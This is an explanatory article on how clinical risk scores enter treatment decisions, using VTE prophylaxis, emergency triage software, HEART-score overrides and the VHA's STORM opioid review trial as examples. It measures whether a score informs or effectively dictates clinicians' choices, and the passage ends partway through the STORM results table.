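# Risk scores in clinical treatment allocation: when a score informs a clinician's decision and when it effectively decides

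## How a risk score enters a treatment decision

A risk score is a number computed from a patient's data that estimates the chance or size of a future outcome, such as death within a year. Hospitals use risk scores to decide whom to see first and who gets a scarce treatment, and insurers use them to decide whose care to pay for. Sometimes a clinician weighs the score against everything else she knows about the patient, and sometimes the score determines the decision unless someone intervenes. The two cases can look alike in the records, which may show a score and a clinician's name under the decision in both. The difference is whether a different score would have changed the patient's treatment, which researchers can measure.

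### Building a score

Cleveland Clinic, a hospital system with sites in Ohio and Florida, uses a score to predict venous thromboembolism (VTE), a blood clot that forms in a vein and can travel to the lungs. Illness and bed rest make such clots more likely. Small doses of a blood thinner such as heparin prevent some of them, but they require injections, add expense and occasionally cause serious bleeding. *Use of a Risk Assessment Model for Venous Thromboembolism* (Gunaratne, Schulte and colleagues, 2025) describes how the score works. Its developers used the records of more than 160,000 patients to fit a logistic regression, a standard formula that turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability. The score predicts the probability of a clot within 14 days from twelve inputs, including active cancer, an earlier clot, respiratory failure and how much the patient moves about. Age, sex and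 body mass index did not improve the predictions, so the developers left them out. The admitting doctor enters the twelve inputs and the software returns a percentage.

A score is well calibrated if its predicted risks match how often the event happens. For example, about 2 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 2% should go on to have it. Discrimination is how well a score gives higher numbers to patients who will have the event than to patients who will not. Researchers usually report it as the AUROC, which runs from 0.5 for a model that does no better than chance to 1 for a perfect one. A model can discriminate well and still be badly calibrated. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, imagine dividing every probability from an ovarian cancer model by 100. The ranking, and so the AUROC, would stay the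 same, but even a woman at extreme risk would fall below the level at which surgeons act. Any system that acts at a fixed percentage therefore depends on calibration, which developers often neglect to report. Ashour and El-Banna (2026) reviewed 27 studies of AI and remote triage and found the reporting of calibration incomplete.

Mittman and Rothberg (2026) checked the Cleveland Clinic model in *Estimated impact of model‐guided venous thromboembolism prophylaxis versus real‐world practice*. They sorted 46,025 inpatients by predicted risk and counted the clots in each group. The predictions matched the counts well but were somewhat high. Many of these patients had received the blood thinner, which prevented some of the predicted clots. Any score that prompts effective treatment will appear to overestimate risk for the same reason.

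Calibration also describes groups, and the estimate for a single patient is much less stable. In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) trained 59,400 models to estimate whether an ovarian tumour was malignant, varying the type of model, the data handling, the hospital that supplied the training patients and the random sample drawn. They then ran every model on the same 100 women. Even with 10,000 training patients per model and an average AUROC above 0.9, the middle 95% of estimates for one woman typically spanned 39 percentage points. On average, 11% of the models disagreed with the majority about whether a woman's risk was above the 10% threshold for surgery. Barreñada and colleagues conclude that algorithms should "inform, not dictate" care. They do not conclude that hospitals should drop such models, since a model can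 improve results across a population even when its individual estimates are unstable.

### From a probability to an action

A threshold is the score at which the recommended or automatic action changes. For example, according to *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025), American guidelines on preventive treatment for breast cancer have recommended aggressive treatment once a National Cancer Institute calculator puts a woman's risk above a set figure.

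In principle, the right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose operating on a malignant tumour brings a benefit B, and operating on a benign one does a harm H. If the probability of malignancy is p, surgery is worthwhile when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H, or equivalently when p is greater than H ÷ (B + H). If the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold is 1 ÷ 10, or 10%. Van Calster and colleagues interpret a 10% threshold as accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one. Clinicians they consulted in several countries wanted thresholds from 5% to 40%, so choosing one involves a value judgement that more data cannot settle.

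Many thresholds are set in other ways. Cleveland Clinic's tool labels a patient high-risk above 0.75%, which its developers chose because it maximises the Youden index: sensitivity (the share of true cases above the threshold) plus specificity (the share of non-cases below it), minus one. Van Calster and colleagues reject this method for clinical use because it weights sensitivity and specificity equally, and the two almost never carry equal weight in medicine. Other thresholds depend on capacity. *Timing of 30-Day Hospital Readmission Risk and Its Implications for Clinical Utility* models offering help to the 5%, 10% or 20% of discharged patients with the highest predicted risk. Under such a rule, whether a patient gets help depends partly on other patients' predicted risks.

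### High risk and likely benefit

Using a risk-score threshold to allocate treatment assumes that the patients at highest risk are the ones to treat. *A Conformal Selection Framework for Individual Treatment Beneficiaries with Auxiliary External Data* (2026) separates the question "Who is high-risk?" from "Who benefits more from treatment?"

A patient's clot risk alone doesn't show whether a blood thinner will help, because the drug also raises the risk of bleeding. Mittman and Rothberg assume in their main estimate that the drug cuts the risk of a clot by 52% and raises the risk of major bleeding by 37%. For two imaginary patients who each have a 1% risk of a clot, it would remove about 0.5 percentage points of clot risk. It would add less than 0.1 points of bleeding risk for a patient who started at 0.2%, but more than 0.7 points for one who started at 2%. The drug therefore helps the first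 patient and probably harms the second, even though their clot scores are identical. Doctors in the study hardly adjusted for bleeding risk, and gave the drug to 66% of the patients whose predicted bleeding risk was 10% or more.

A score sometimes predicts well but fails to identify the patients whom the treatment helps. *Effectiveness of multidisciplinary team case management* examined a programme of coordinated care for patients at risk of hospital admission. Patients with higher scores had more admissions later, but they gained no more from the programme than the others, and their emergency admissions rose slightly. A randomised trial in Wales, *Effects and costs of implementing predictive risk stratification in primary care*, gave general practices a tool to identify patients at high risk of emergency admission. The trial found that this increased unplanned care, which policy had assumed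 it would reduce. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) acknowledges a moral case for treating those in greatest need first even where others would gain more, but that is a separate argument, which good calibration does not support.

### Who acts on the score

The default is what happens to the patient if no clinician does anything after the software produces the score. Much turns on it. Hospitals and insurers connect scores to treatment in roughly five ways:

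- The clinician sees the score and chooses. Nothing follows from the number alone. This is the ordinary form of clinical decision support, meaning software that gives a clinician patient-specific information or recommendations.
- The score compels a review. Above the threshold a clinician must examine the individual case, with the power to reach a different result from the one the score suggests.
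- The score sets a default that a clinician may reverse. The order for the drug is already ticked, say, and the patient gets it unless the doctor unticks it. To depart from what the score recommends is an override, and here an override takes effort while agreement takes none.
- The score acts with no review. The software books the appointment, refuses the claim or moves the patient up the list, and no clinician looks at the case first.
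- A clinician signs without reviewing. She lacks the time, information or authority to change the result, so the review is nominal and the score has the same effect as if nobody had signed.

The same kind of prediction can enter a treatment decision in more than one way. At Cleveland Clinic, doctors must acknowledge a patient's clot risk before they can enter admission orders, but they are then free to choose what to order. *AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support to Reduce Hospital-Acquired Venous Thromboembolism* (Walsh, Long and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of an alert that recommends preventive treatment when a patient who may be at high risk has none. Gunaratne and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which doctors responded to only 30% to 38% of alerts that arrived after they had failed to prescribe. They suspect that doctors are more open to a risk estimate they see before deciding.

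Practice on the ward can also differ from the written arrangement. Cleveland Clinic made its calculator compulsory, but doctors at one of its ten hospitals admitted 45% of patients without it. Some deselected the calculator, and others did not use the standard order form. A review done in name only is harder to detect than a skipped calculator, because it leaves the same signature as a real review.

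### Two tests for telling "informs" from "decides"

The swap test holds the patient's facts fixed, changes only the score and asks whether the treatment changes. The jump test looks at real patients on either side of a threshold:

jump = treatment rate just above the threshold − treatment rate just below it

At the threshold, a jump of 1 means the score determines treatment, and a jump of 0 means crossing the threshold makes no difference.

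In an example with invented numbers, two hospitals, Northside and Southside, use the same score for the same drug, with a threshold of 20%. Each has 200 patients who score 19% and 200 who score 20%. Northside's doctors treat 60 of the patients at 19% and 90 of those at 20%, so the treatment rate jumps by 0.15, from 0.30 to 0.45. Southside's doctors treat 6 and 194, a jump of 0.94, from 0.03 to 0.97. Patients one point apart are nearly identical, so doctors who weighed each case on its facts would not treat almost everyone on one side of the threshold and almost no one on the other. Both hospitals then run a swap test, in which one group of doctors sees 100 case files marked 19% and a comparable group sees the same files marked 21%. Northside's doctors treat 31 patients when the files are marked 19% and 45 when they are marked 21%, while Southside's treat 4 and 96. The score therefore informs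 the doctors' decisions at Northside but effectively makes them at Southside, even if Southside's policy leaves every choice to the doctor.

Real tests that swap the score a doctor sees are rare, because nobody may knowingly show a doctor a worse score than the patient deserves. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem in university admissions. The researchers built two models of similar accuracy that put more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For each of 19,545 applications, they chose at random which model's score the admissions officer would see. A more favourable score did not meaningfully raise the chance of admission. However, the officers also had essays and recommendation letters, and the university applied no threshold, so the result is weak evidence of how a hurried doctor would respond to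 a red flag on the screen. The same method would work in medicine, where equally good models disagree just as much.

A change of formula can also serve as a swap test. In the United States, a patient with failing kidneys can begin to build up waiting time for a transplant once estimated kidney function falls to about 20, as *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* explains. The estimate is not strictly a risk score, because it describes present function, but it works as one. Older equations included the patient's race and could overestimate kidney function in Black patients. From July 2022 the national transplant network required an equation without race, and according to *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, this made Black patients eligible for referral at the same stage of disease as everyone else. The new equation did not change their kidneys,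 so the estimate itself determined when their waiting time could start.

Asking clinicians whether a score swayed them is a poor way to find out whether it changed their decisions. In *Impact of the VTE-PREDICT calculator on clinicians' decision making*, a randomised trial with fictional patients, most clinicians said a clot-risk calculator had contributed to their decisions, whether or not they had changed any of them.

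The jump test needs only ordinary records. It uses a method statisticians call regression discontinuity. *Regression Discontinuity for Causal Effect Estimation in Epidemiology* distinguishes "sharp" thresholds, where the score fully determines treatment, from "fuzzy" ones, where it partly does. A screening programme for older people, described in *Can routine assessment of older people's mental health lead to improved outcomes*, had a nearly sharp threshold. Of the 52 people who scored 10 or more on a depression questionnaire, 51 had a letter sent to their family doctor, and the other had refused consent.

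Statin prescribing in England is an example of a fuzzy threshold. Between 2008 and 2014, England's treatment guideline body told family doctors to prescribe these cholesterol-lowering drugs to patients whose ten-year risk of heart disease or stroke was 20% or more on a score called QRISK. (It has since lowered the threshold to 10%.) *Regression discontinuity analysis for pharmacovigilance* (Scott, Redaniel and colleagues, 2022) examined prescriptions from 2010 to 2013. Doctors soon prescribed a statin to 9.7% of patients who scored 19 and to 18.1% of those who scored 20. A fitted model estimated the jump at 9 percentage points. Even among practices that followed the guideline more closely, it was only 18 points. The recommendation changed some doctors' decisions at the threshold, but most patients above it were not treated.

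Labelling a result can influence a doctor's decision more than the number alone. Laboratories flag a blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA) as "abnormal" above a limit that varies with age, although the risk of cancer rises smoothly through that limit. Lewicki, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Abnormal Flagging of Prostate Specific Antigen Screening Tests*, found that the flag multiplied the odds of referral to a specialist by about ten. The resulting jump in the probability of referral depends on the starting rate. From 3%, for example, tenfold odds give about 24%, a jump of 21 percentage points. Doctors referred only about half of flagged patients, so they still used some discretion.

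The jump test measures a score's influence only at the official threshold, so it shows no jump when doctors follow the percentage closely but ignore the threshold. It also cannot distinguish a score that determines treatment automatically from one whose recommendation a clinician approves without reading, since both give a jump near 1. Distinguishing them requires knowing what the clinician saw and how long she spent on it. The override rate is the share of recommendations from which clinicians depart. It does not by itself show how much the score influences them, because a doctor who never overrides may simply agree with the recommendations.

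### Inferring a threshold from what doctors do

Doctors also have their own thresholds. In *Determinants of Physicians' Referrals for Suspected Cancer Given a Risk-Prediction Algorithm*, Kostopoulou, Pálfi and colleagues found that algorithmic estimates appear to influence referrals without replacing a doctor's "internal threshold for action", which depends on how the doctor weighs a missed cancer against an unnecessary referral. Doctors may not be able to state this threshold accurately, but their prescriptions give some indication of it.

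In *What constitutes high risk for venous thromboembolism?*, Mittman, Hu and colleagues (2026) used the records of 47,889 Cleveland Clinic inpatients from 2017 to 2020 to calculate each patient's clot risk. They then fitted a curve in which the log-odds of receiving a blood thinner equal a + b × risk. Doctors as a group are evenly split on treatment where the log-odds are zero, at a risk of −a ÷ b, which was 1.25%. When the researchers asked 214 of the system's doctors what probability they would call high risk, the median answer was 5%, which few patients reach. In a cost-effectiveness model, the threshold was 1%, or 0.3% if cost was ignored, which would mean treating everybody.

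The 1.25% estimate is somewhat doubtful. Doctors gave the drug to 61% of the patients, though only 26% had a predicted risk above that figure. Mittman and Rothberg studied almost the same patients and found treatment rates of 50% to 87% across the risk groups, which would place the point where half of patients are treated near the bottom of the risk scale. A single smooth curve may fit badly among low-risk patients, who make up most of the cohort. The method is reasonable in principle, but its result depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

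It becomes more telling when the hospital has a threshold of its own to compare. An earlier version of the study, Mittman, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *What Constitutes High Risk for Venous Thromboembolism?*, covered a later period, when the calculator was compulsory and labelled patients high-risk above 0.75%. Had the score decided, treatment would have leapt from almost nobody to almost everybody at 0.75%, and the even split would have fallen exactly there. It fell at 0.55%, on a gradual slope. (The 2026 study used an updated model, so 0.55% and 1.25% are not on the same scale; the share of patients above the line was similar, 29% and 26%.)

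Gunaratne and colleagues followed the same compulsory calculator through 131,441 admissions up to March 2023. Doctors prescribed the drug to 44% of patients when they used the calculator and 73% when they did not. They had some choice in whether to use it, which makes the comparison less reliable, but an earlier randomised trial had found almost the same gap. Among patients with a score, doctors treated 96% of those labelled high-risk and 37% of those labelled low-risk. This 59-point difference is larger than the jump at the 0.75% threshold, because most low-risk patients were well below it. Above the threshold, doctors treated about 95% of patients regardless of risk. Below it, the rate fell with risk, but only to 30% among the patients least likely to have a clot. Some doctors gave the drug to fewer than 2% of their low-risk patients, while eighteen gave it to all of them.

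## Emergency departments: nurses and doctors who depart from a score

When a patient arrives at an emergency department, a nurse usually decides within minutes how long she can safely wait. This first step is called triage. Most American departments use the Emergency Severity Index, a scale from level 1 (most urgent) to level 5 (least urgent). Staff see patients at levels 1 and 2 almost at once and often send those at levels 4 and 5 to a separate area for quick treatment. According to ACEP Now's *Data driven approach yields new approach for emergency department triage* (2023), 50% to 70% of patients are at level 3, where waits are long and the course of care is least certain. The article also summarises a study by Sax and colleagues of 5.3 million visits to 21 hospitals, in which nurses gave about one patient in three the wrong level and put only 66% of those who needed life-stabilising treatment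 at level 1 or 2.

### A suggested level on the triage nurse's screen

TriageGO is software that suggests a triage level to the nurse. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed it, and Radiometer, a subsidiary of the Danaher Corporation, sells it. The nurse enters what she would record anyway: the patient's age and sex, how he arrived, his vital signs, his main complaint and his current medical problems (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, 2026). From these the software estimates how likely he is to need critical care, to need emergency surgery and to be admitted to the hospital. The developers define critical care as admission to intensive care or death in hospital. If the probability of critical care or surgery reaches a set threshold, the software recommends level 1 or 2. For other patients, the probability of admission guides the choice between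 levels 3, 4 and 5.

The recommendation appears within seconds, with a short explanation in ordinary language. The explanation is based on Shapley values, which measure how far each input raised or lowered the prediction. The nurse then marks whether she agrees and enters her own level (Jikguard, *What if AI ran ER triage?*, 2025). Her level is the one that counts, so the recommendation sets no default, and disagreeing takes little more effort than agreeing.

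In some hospitals, the nurse chooses a triage level before the software responds. At Inspira Health, software called KATE notifies the nurse when her chosen level does not fit the patient's predicted risk, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI and triage redesign inside Inspira Health's emergency department transformation*. Under-triage of high-risk patients there fell from 51.1% to 39.9% after the rollout. This order also lets the hospital compare the nurse's first judgement with her final one.

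*Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care* (Taylor, Chmura and colleagues, 2025) compared 174,648 visits in the 180 days before and after three departments introduced TriageGO. With the software, nurses identified 83.1% of the patients who went on to need critical care, up from 78.8%. The median time to reach a care area fell from 12 minutes to 8.

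Levin and colleagues also report that the share of patients at levels 4 and 5 rose from 23.9% to 35.4%, while the share at level 3 fell from 48.8% to 39.7%. The share at the two most urgent levels therefore fell from 27.3% to 24.9%. Nurses found more of the critically ill patients while calling fewer patients urgent, which greater caution alone could not explain. If the mix of patients was the same in both periods, at least 11.5% of them were placed in a different band of the scale with the software than they would have been without it.

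The mix of patients may have differed between the two periods, because Taylor and colleagues compared the six months before each department started using the software with the six months after, and these fall in opposite halves of the year. The first department started in May 2021, so its "before" period included the pandemic winter of 2020–21. The three departments started at different times over nearly two years, which may have reduced some of these differences. Median length of stay fell from 311 minutes to 292, and the researchers attributed 15.6 minutes of that drop to the software after adjusting for other differences. They did not establish whether faster and more accurate triage improved patients' health after they left the department.

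Several of the researchers have a financial interest in the product. Levin (2026) discloses that he and Jeremiah Hinson, a co-author of the 2025 evaluation, work for a Danaher subsidiary, and that they and Johns Hopkins are entitled to royalties on the technology. Taylor reports research funding from Beckman Coulter, another Danaher subsidiary. Replication by researchers with no stake in the software would be valuable because the results of a before-and-after study depend heavily on which differences the researchers adjust for.

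### Nurses who agreed often and nurses who agreed rarely

Taylor and colleagues also grouped the nurses by how often they agreed with the software. In the passage that Jikguard quotes, they report that nurses with high agreement rates generally did better than the software alone, while those with low rates "universally performed worse than the AI alone". The researchers caution that the nurses with high agreement rates may have been better nurses, who could tell when to follow a recommendation.

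That caution is right, but the comparison still provides some evidence about the overrides. A nurse who agrees with the software assigns the same triage level, so if both are judged on the same patients, she can do better or worse than the software only when she disagrees. On balance, the high-agreement nurses' overrides improved triage and the low-agreement nurses' overrides made it worse. Pressing every nurse to agree more would be a poor response, because complete agreement would raise the low-agreement group to the software's standard but lower the high-agreement group to it.

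Other evidence is less favourable to nurses' judgement. In a 2025 study by Nover and colleagues, summarised by the medical reference service epocrates, triage nurses predicted which patients the hospital would admit. The nurses were right 81.6% of the time and a machine-learning model 85.4%. Combining their predictions with the model's did no better than the model alone. However, predicting admission is a narrower task than setting urgency, and making a forecast for every patient differs from deciding to override a score in a few selected cases.

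None of these comparisons measures how strongly a recommendation influences the level a nurse assigns. A hospital that stores TriageGO's probabilities alongside the nurses' levels could measure this with the jump test, by comparing patients just above and just below the threshold for level 2.

### Chest-pain patients admitted despite a low score

Doctors who see patients with chest pain often use the HEART score, which is simple enough to add up by hand. Each of its five components contributes 0, 1 or 2 points:

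- **History:** how strongly the patient's account suggests a heart problem, in the doctor's judgement.
- **Electrocardiogram:** how abnormal the tracing of the heart's electrical activity is.
- **Age:** no points below 45, one from 45 to 64 and two from 65.
- **Risk factors:** conditions and habits such as diabetes, high blood pressure and smoking.
- **Troponin:** the blood level of a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. A result below the laboratory's upper limit earns no points, one up to three times the limit earns one, and a higher result earns two.

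A HEART score below 4 is low-risk, and doctors can often send these patients home. Mark (2021) reports that with the HEART Pathway, a protocol built on the score, more than 99% of patients classed as low-risk have no major cardiac event in the following 30 to 45 days.

Wang, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Hospital Admission Despite Low-Risk History, Electrocardiogram, Age, Risk factors, and Troponin (HEART)*, studied patients whom doctors admitted despite a low HEART score. They used records from 2021 to 2023 at six emergency departments in one regional health system, where no protocol tied the treating doctors' admission decisions to the score. Doctors admitted 2,101 (6.3%) of the 33,392 patients with a low score. Within 30 days, 1.90% of the admitted patients had a major cardiac event, compared with 0.26% of those sent home. After adjustment for age, sex, ethnicity, hospital, total score,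 heart failure and kidney disease, the odds of an event were 5.16 times as high among the admitted patients (95% confidence interval 3.40 to 7.82).

To some extent the doctors saw what the score missed, but much of what they saw was already in the patient's record. A statistical model that used only recorded features predicted well which patients they would admit, with an AUROC of 0.839. The admitted patients more often had a suspicious history, an abnormal electrocardiogram or a raised troponin. Some of these facts had gone into the score, but adding up the points hid them. A young patient with no other points and a troponin four times the limit scores 2, the same as a healthy 70-year-old. Doctors treated such patients differently, admitting 19 of the 21 low-scoring patients who had the maximum two points for troponin.

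Wang and colleagues adjusted the fivefold odds for the total score but not for its separate components, so they counted information lost in the total as part of the doctors' judgement. The abstract lists the change in troponin between successive tests among the adjustments, but the reported outcome model does not include it. Such a change occurred in 4.9% of admitted patients and 0.1% of the others. A better score might therefore capture part of the apparent value of the doctors' judgement. Other influences are harder to recover from records, such as pain that returned during the visit, an old test result, or doubt that the patient could see a cardiologist soon.

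Closer detection in hospital is the other main explanation, and the individual events help to test it.

| Event within 30 days | Admitted (2,101) | Sent home (31,291) |
|---|---|---|
| Death from any cause | 10 (0.48%) | 20 (0.06%) |
| Heart attack | 1 (0.05%) | 11 (0.04%) |
| Artery reopened, usually with a stent | 24 (1.14%) | 43 (0.14%) |
| Bypass surgery | 5 (0.24%) | 6 (0.02%) |
| Any of these | 40 (1.90%) | 80 (0.26%) |

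Procedures make up 29 of the 40 events among admitted patients. Doctors carry out these procedures after tests reveal a narrowed artery, and admitted patients are more likely to have the tests. Admission can therefore lead to a procedure that counts as an event and makes the admission seem justified. Heart attacks, which depend less on the doctor's choices, were about equally rare in both groups. However, this comparison is weaker than it looks because some heart attacks that led to a stent may be counted only as stents. The rows add up exactly to the totals, which suggests that the researchers counted each patient under one heading.

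Missed deaths do not easily explain the difference in death rates between admitted patients and those sent home. Wang and colleagues warn that their records could have missed deaths outside the health system, particularly among patients sent home. But for that group's death rate to reach 0.48%, the records would have to have captured only 20 of about 149 deaths. Differences in underlying health are a more likely explanation. The admitted patients were four years older on average and about four times as likely to have heart failure or kidney disease. The adjusted model accounts for these conditions, but it covers all events together, and there were too few deaths to analyse separately. Some of the deaths may also have been unrelated to the heart.

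The evidence supports a modest version of the original reading. Doctors picked out a group at higher risk than their scores implied, mostly by considering facts that a single total does not show. It is unknown whether admission helped these patients. Hospital treatment may have prevented some heart attacks and deaths, in which case the comparison understates the risk the doctors had recognised. Still, 98% of the patients they admitted had no event, and two-thirds of all events happened to patients they had sent home.

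Decisions to override the score varied by hospital and by patients' race and ethnicity. After adjustment for recorded features, the odds of admission at one hospital were a fifth of those at another. Doctors were also less likely to admit Black and Hispanic patients than white patients with similar recorded features. Black patients later had fewer events, but admission itself leads to more tests and procedures, so this does not establish whether the difference in admissions was justified.

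Some overrides may not appear in the count. Doctors score the history component by judgement, so a worried doctor can give it an extra point. If that lifts the total from 3 to 4, the patient leaves the low-risk group and her admission looks like compliance with the score. The study also excluded patients with scores of 4 or more whom doctors sent home, so it doesn't count departures in that direction.

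### What an override rate measures

The 6.3% override rate for low HEART scores is far below the rates reported for drug-safety alerts, the warnings that appear when a doctor prescribes something that may harm the patient. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) cites reviews in which clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of such alerts, or 46% to 96% in more recent work. A common explanation is alert fatigue, in which clinicians who see many warnings, most of them irrelevant to the patient, start to dismiss them with little thought. The paper also cites research linking alert fatigue to heavy workloads and repeated exposure to the same alerts.

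Override rates this far apart are little evidence of whose clinicians are more careful, because they depend on what the software recommends and how cautious it is. *A Prospective, Observational Study Evaluating the Impact and Safety of an Emergency Physician Collaboration With a Nurse Triage Phone Line* covers 15,196 calls in which an emergency doctor gave a recommendation after triage software had made one. The software had recommended immediate care in 73% of them. The doctors agreed with the software in 56.0% of calls, lowered the urgency in 34.0% and raised it in 10.0%. The override rate was therefore 44%, and more than three-quarters of the overrides lowered the urgency. The override rate alone doesn't show that direction, which matters because wrongly lowering a patient's urgency is usually more dangerous than wrongly raising it.

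An override can also have little to do with the quality of the recommendation. Singh and colleagues distinguish five kinds of override. The clinician may have information about the patient that the software lacks. She may weigh the same facts differently, which is the only straightforward medical disagreement of the five. She may agree but have no time to act that day, or have to follow a local protocol that takes precedence. She may also lack the skill or confidence to give the recommended treatment, and refer the patient elsewhere.

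Someone has to examine the case to judge whether an override was appropriate. Cho, Slight and colleagues (2014) did this in *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, which studied alerts about drugs that can be dangerous when the kidneys work poorly. At 36 primary care practices in the Boston area, prescribers overrode 3,221 of 4,120 alerts, or 78.2%. The researchers reviewed a sample of 289 overrides by looking at six months of kidney tests, searching the notes for evidence supporting the prescriber's stated reason, and checking whether the patient had already tried a substitute drug. They judged 29.4% of the overrides appropriate, compared with 63% in the same group's earlier work on drug-interaction alerts.

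In the sample, the most frequent overriders dismissed 95.0% of their alerts and the others 78.9%. The share of overrides that were appropriate was only slightly lower in the first group, at 28.4% against 31.6%. Whether the prescription was new made a much larger difference. Among doctors and nurse practitioners, 35.8% of overrides were appropriate when they renewed a drug, against 4.7% when they started a new one. When a patient has taken a drug safely for years, the prescriber has some reason to renew it, but the patient has no such history with a new drug. Cho and colleagues judged the prescribing decisions and did not measure harm to patients. They also acknowledge that the best override rate is unknown.

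Low override rates are just as hard to interpret. Singh and colleagues imagine an inexperienced clinician who accepts 95% of recommendations because she rarely questions them. A careful clinician using good software could have the same acceptance rate. In a hypothetical example, two triage nurses each receive 1,000 recommendations, 60 of which are wrong, and each nurse changes 50. The first nurse assesses every patient herself and changes the recommended level when it doesn't fit her findings. The second accepts every recommendation unless the fast-track area is full, in which case she moves some patients to another level. Her changes are unrelated to the software's mistakes, so she changes about 3 wrong recommendations and 47 right ones.

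| | Careful review | Deference |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Wrong recommendations corrected | 45 of 60 | 3 of 60 |
| Right recommendations changed to wrong ones | 5 of 940 | 47 of 940 |
| Patients left with a wrong level | 20 | 104 |

The software alone would have left 60 patients with a wrong level, so the first nurse removes two-thirds of the errors and the second adds to them. Reviewing their overrides, as Cho and colleagues did, would show that 90% of the first nurse's changes were right, compared with 6% of the second's. But this review would not detect deference in a nurse who corrected only the five most obvious mistakes and accepted everything else. All her overrides would be right, yet 55 errors would remain. A hospital therefore has to review a sample of accepted recommendations too, ideally with reviewers who do not know what the software advised.

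Where the right answer is disputed, other data can help show whether nurses are really reviewing cases. Computer logs record how long a nurse had the patient's file open before she confirmed the level, although an experienced nurse may need only seconds at the bedside. If she enters her own level first, the hospital can count how often she switches to the software's level after seeing it, and check whether she was right to. It can also check whether overrides become more common when the software gets worse, for instance after a fault in the data feed, as they should if nurses are really reviewing cases. Researchers can test this directly by deliberately showing clinicians wrong scores.

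The hospital also has to find out whether its nurses are free to disagree, because a low override rate is not evidence of agreement where nurses have no power to override. A recommendation may reach a nurse as an order from a colleague. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes an emergency department in Nevada where software flagged a patient for possible sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The charge nurse then told another nurse, Adam Hart, to take her to a room at once and start intravenous fluids. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI* reports a survey of 1,042 registered nurses by the union National Nurses United, in which 24% said AI had prompted them to make choices they believed were not in patients' best interest. Of those nurses, 17% said they could override the software, 34% needed permission from a doctor or supervisor, and 31% could not override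 it at all. A union survey may attract nurses with complaints, so these percentages may not hold for the profession.

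## Opioid prescriptions for US veterans: a trial of compulsory case review

The Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which runs the US government's hospitals and clinics for veterans, uses a risk score to choose which patients taking opioids will have their cases reviewed, but leaves their treatment to clinicians. Opioids are strong painkillers that can cause addiction and fatal overdose. The score comes from the Stratification Tool for Opioid Risk Mitigation (STORM), which estimates a patient's chance of an overdose or suicide-related event within the next year. In 2018 the VHA required a team of clinicians to review the case of every patient whose score was above a threshold. It later lowered the threshold at different medical centres on randomly assigned dates, which let researchers measure the effect of the requirement.

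### From the score to the review

STORM recalculates its scores every night from the medical record, as Chinman, Gellad and colleagues (2019) explain in *Protocol for evaluating the nationwide implementation of the VA Stratification Tool*. Its inputs include past overdoses and suicide attempts, current prescriptions, mental illness, addiction and other diseases. A dashboard shows clinicians the patient's percentage risk, a label from "low" to "very high", the factors behind the estimate, the precautions already in place and upcoming appointments.

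The federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes the model's accuracy in *Veterans Health Administration Stratification Tool for Opioid Risk Mitigation (STORM) Shows Promise* (2022). Using records from 2010 and 2011, the developers estimated that the 100,000 patients with the highest scores, 8.8% of the total, would include 50.2% of those who went on to have an overdose or suicide event. Earlier methods found about half as many. AHRQ also says the model would wrongly identify only 7.9% of this high-risk group. That cannot be right, because even at the cutoff for the top 5%, a patient's predicted risk is only about 6%, so most high-scoring patients will have no event within the year. The 7.9% is probably the share of all event-free patients whom the model would place in the group.

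The same score may also reflect different levels of risk for different patients. *Differences in adverse outcomes across race and ethnicity among veterans* (2023) examined 84,473 patients with scores from 4.20% to 6.09%. Black patients were less likely than White patients with similar scores to have a recorded adverse event in the next six months. Either STORM overestimates Black patients' risk or VHA records miss more of their events. The Incidental Economist's *VHA's Risk Prediction Model* concludes that the score alone may not fairly identify the veterans who could benefit from a review.

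A notice in March 2018 put the review rule into effect. Each team includes a lead for the medical centre and a clinician from addiction or mental health care, and pain specialists, pharmacists or others join when needed. The team examines the patient's risk factors, prescriptions and existing precautions. It may add measures such as a suicide safety plan, a referral to a pain clinic or a supply of naloxone, a drug that reverses an opioid overdose. It can change the treatment or send recommendations to the patient's own doctors, and it records the review in a standard note. VA's *PM Newsletter* describes these reviews as help for the highest-risk patients beyond the precautions that apply to everyone.

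STORM does not cancel drugs or set doses, so a prescription continues as before unless a clinician acts. Its score therefore gives clinicians no treatment decision to override. They depart from the review requirement only by not doing the review.

### A threshold that moved on random dates

*Effect of a Predictive Analytics-Targeted Program in Patients on Opioids*, by Strombotne, Legler and colleagues, reports the main trial. From April 2018, all 140 VHA medical centres had to review patients with a predicted risk above 16.56%, the top 1% of scores nationally. In February 2019, a randomly chosen half of the centres lowered the threshold to 6.09%, which covered the top 5%. The other half did so in August 2019. This is a stepped-wedge design, in which groups adopt a new rule at different times until all of them have it. It suits a policy that an organisation intends to apply everywhere but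 cannot introduce everywhere at once.

The trial covered 44,042 patients whose scores lay between the two thresholds. Of these, 32,197 entered while their centre still used the higher threshold, and 11,845 entered after it had switched to the lower one. The researchers followed them for up to 127 days. Patients with scores above 16.56% were subject to compulsory review throughout, so the trial could not measure the effect of review on them.

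At a centre that had switched by the spring of 2019, the dashboard labelled a patient with a predicted risk of 10% as "very high" risk, and a team had to review his case. At a centre that had not switched, the same patient would have had a lower label and no compulsory review. The trial therefore resembles a swap test on a national scale, although it changed the label and the duty to review, not the score. According to the protocol, the VHA would make the change without telling the centres.

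| Within 127 days | Higher threshold (32,197) | Lower threshold (11,845) | Adjusted comparison (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case review | 4.2% | 29.8% | Odds ratio 5.13 (3.64 to 7.23) |
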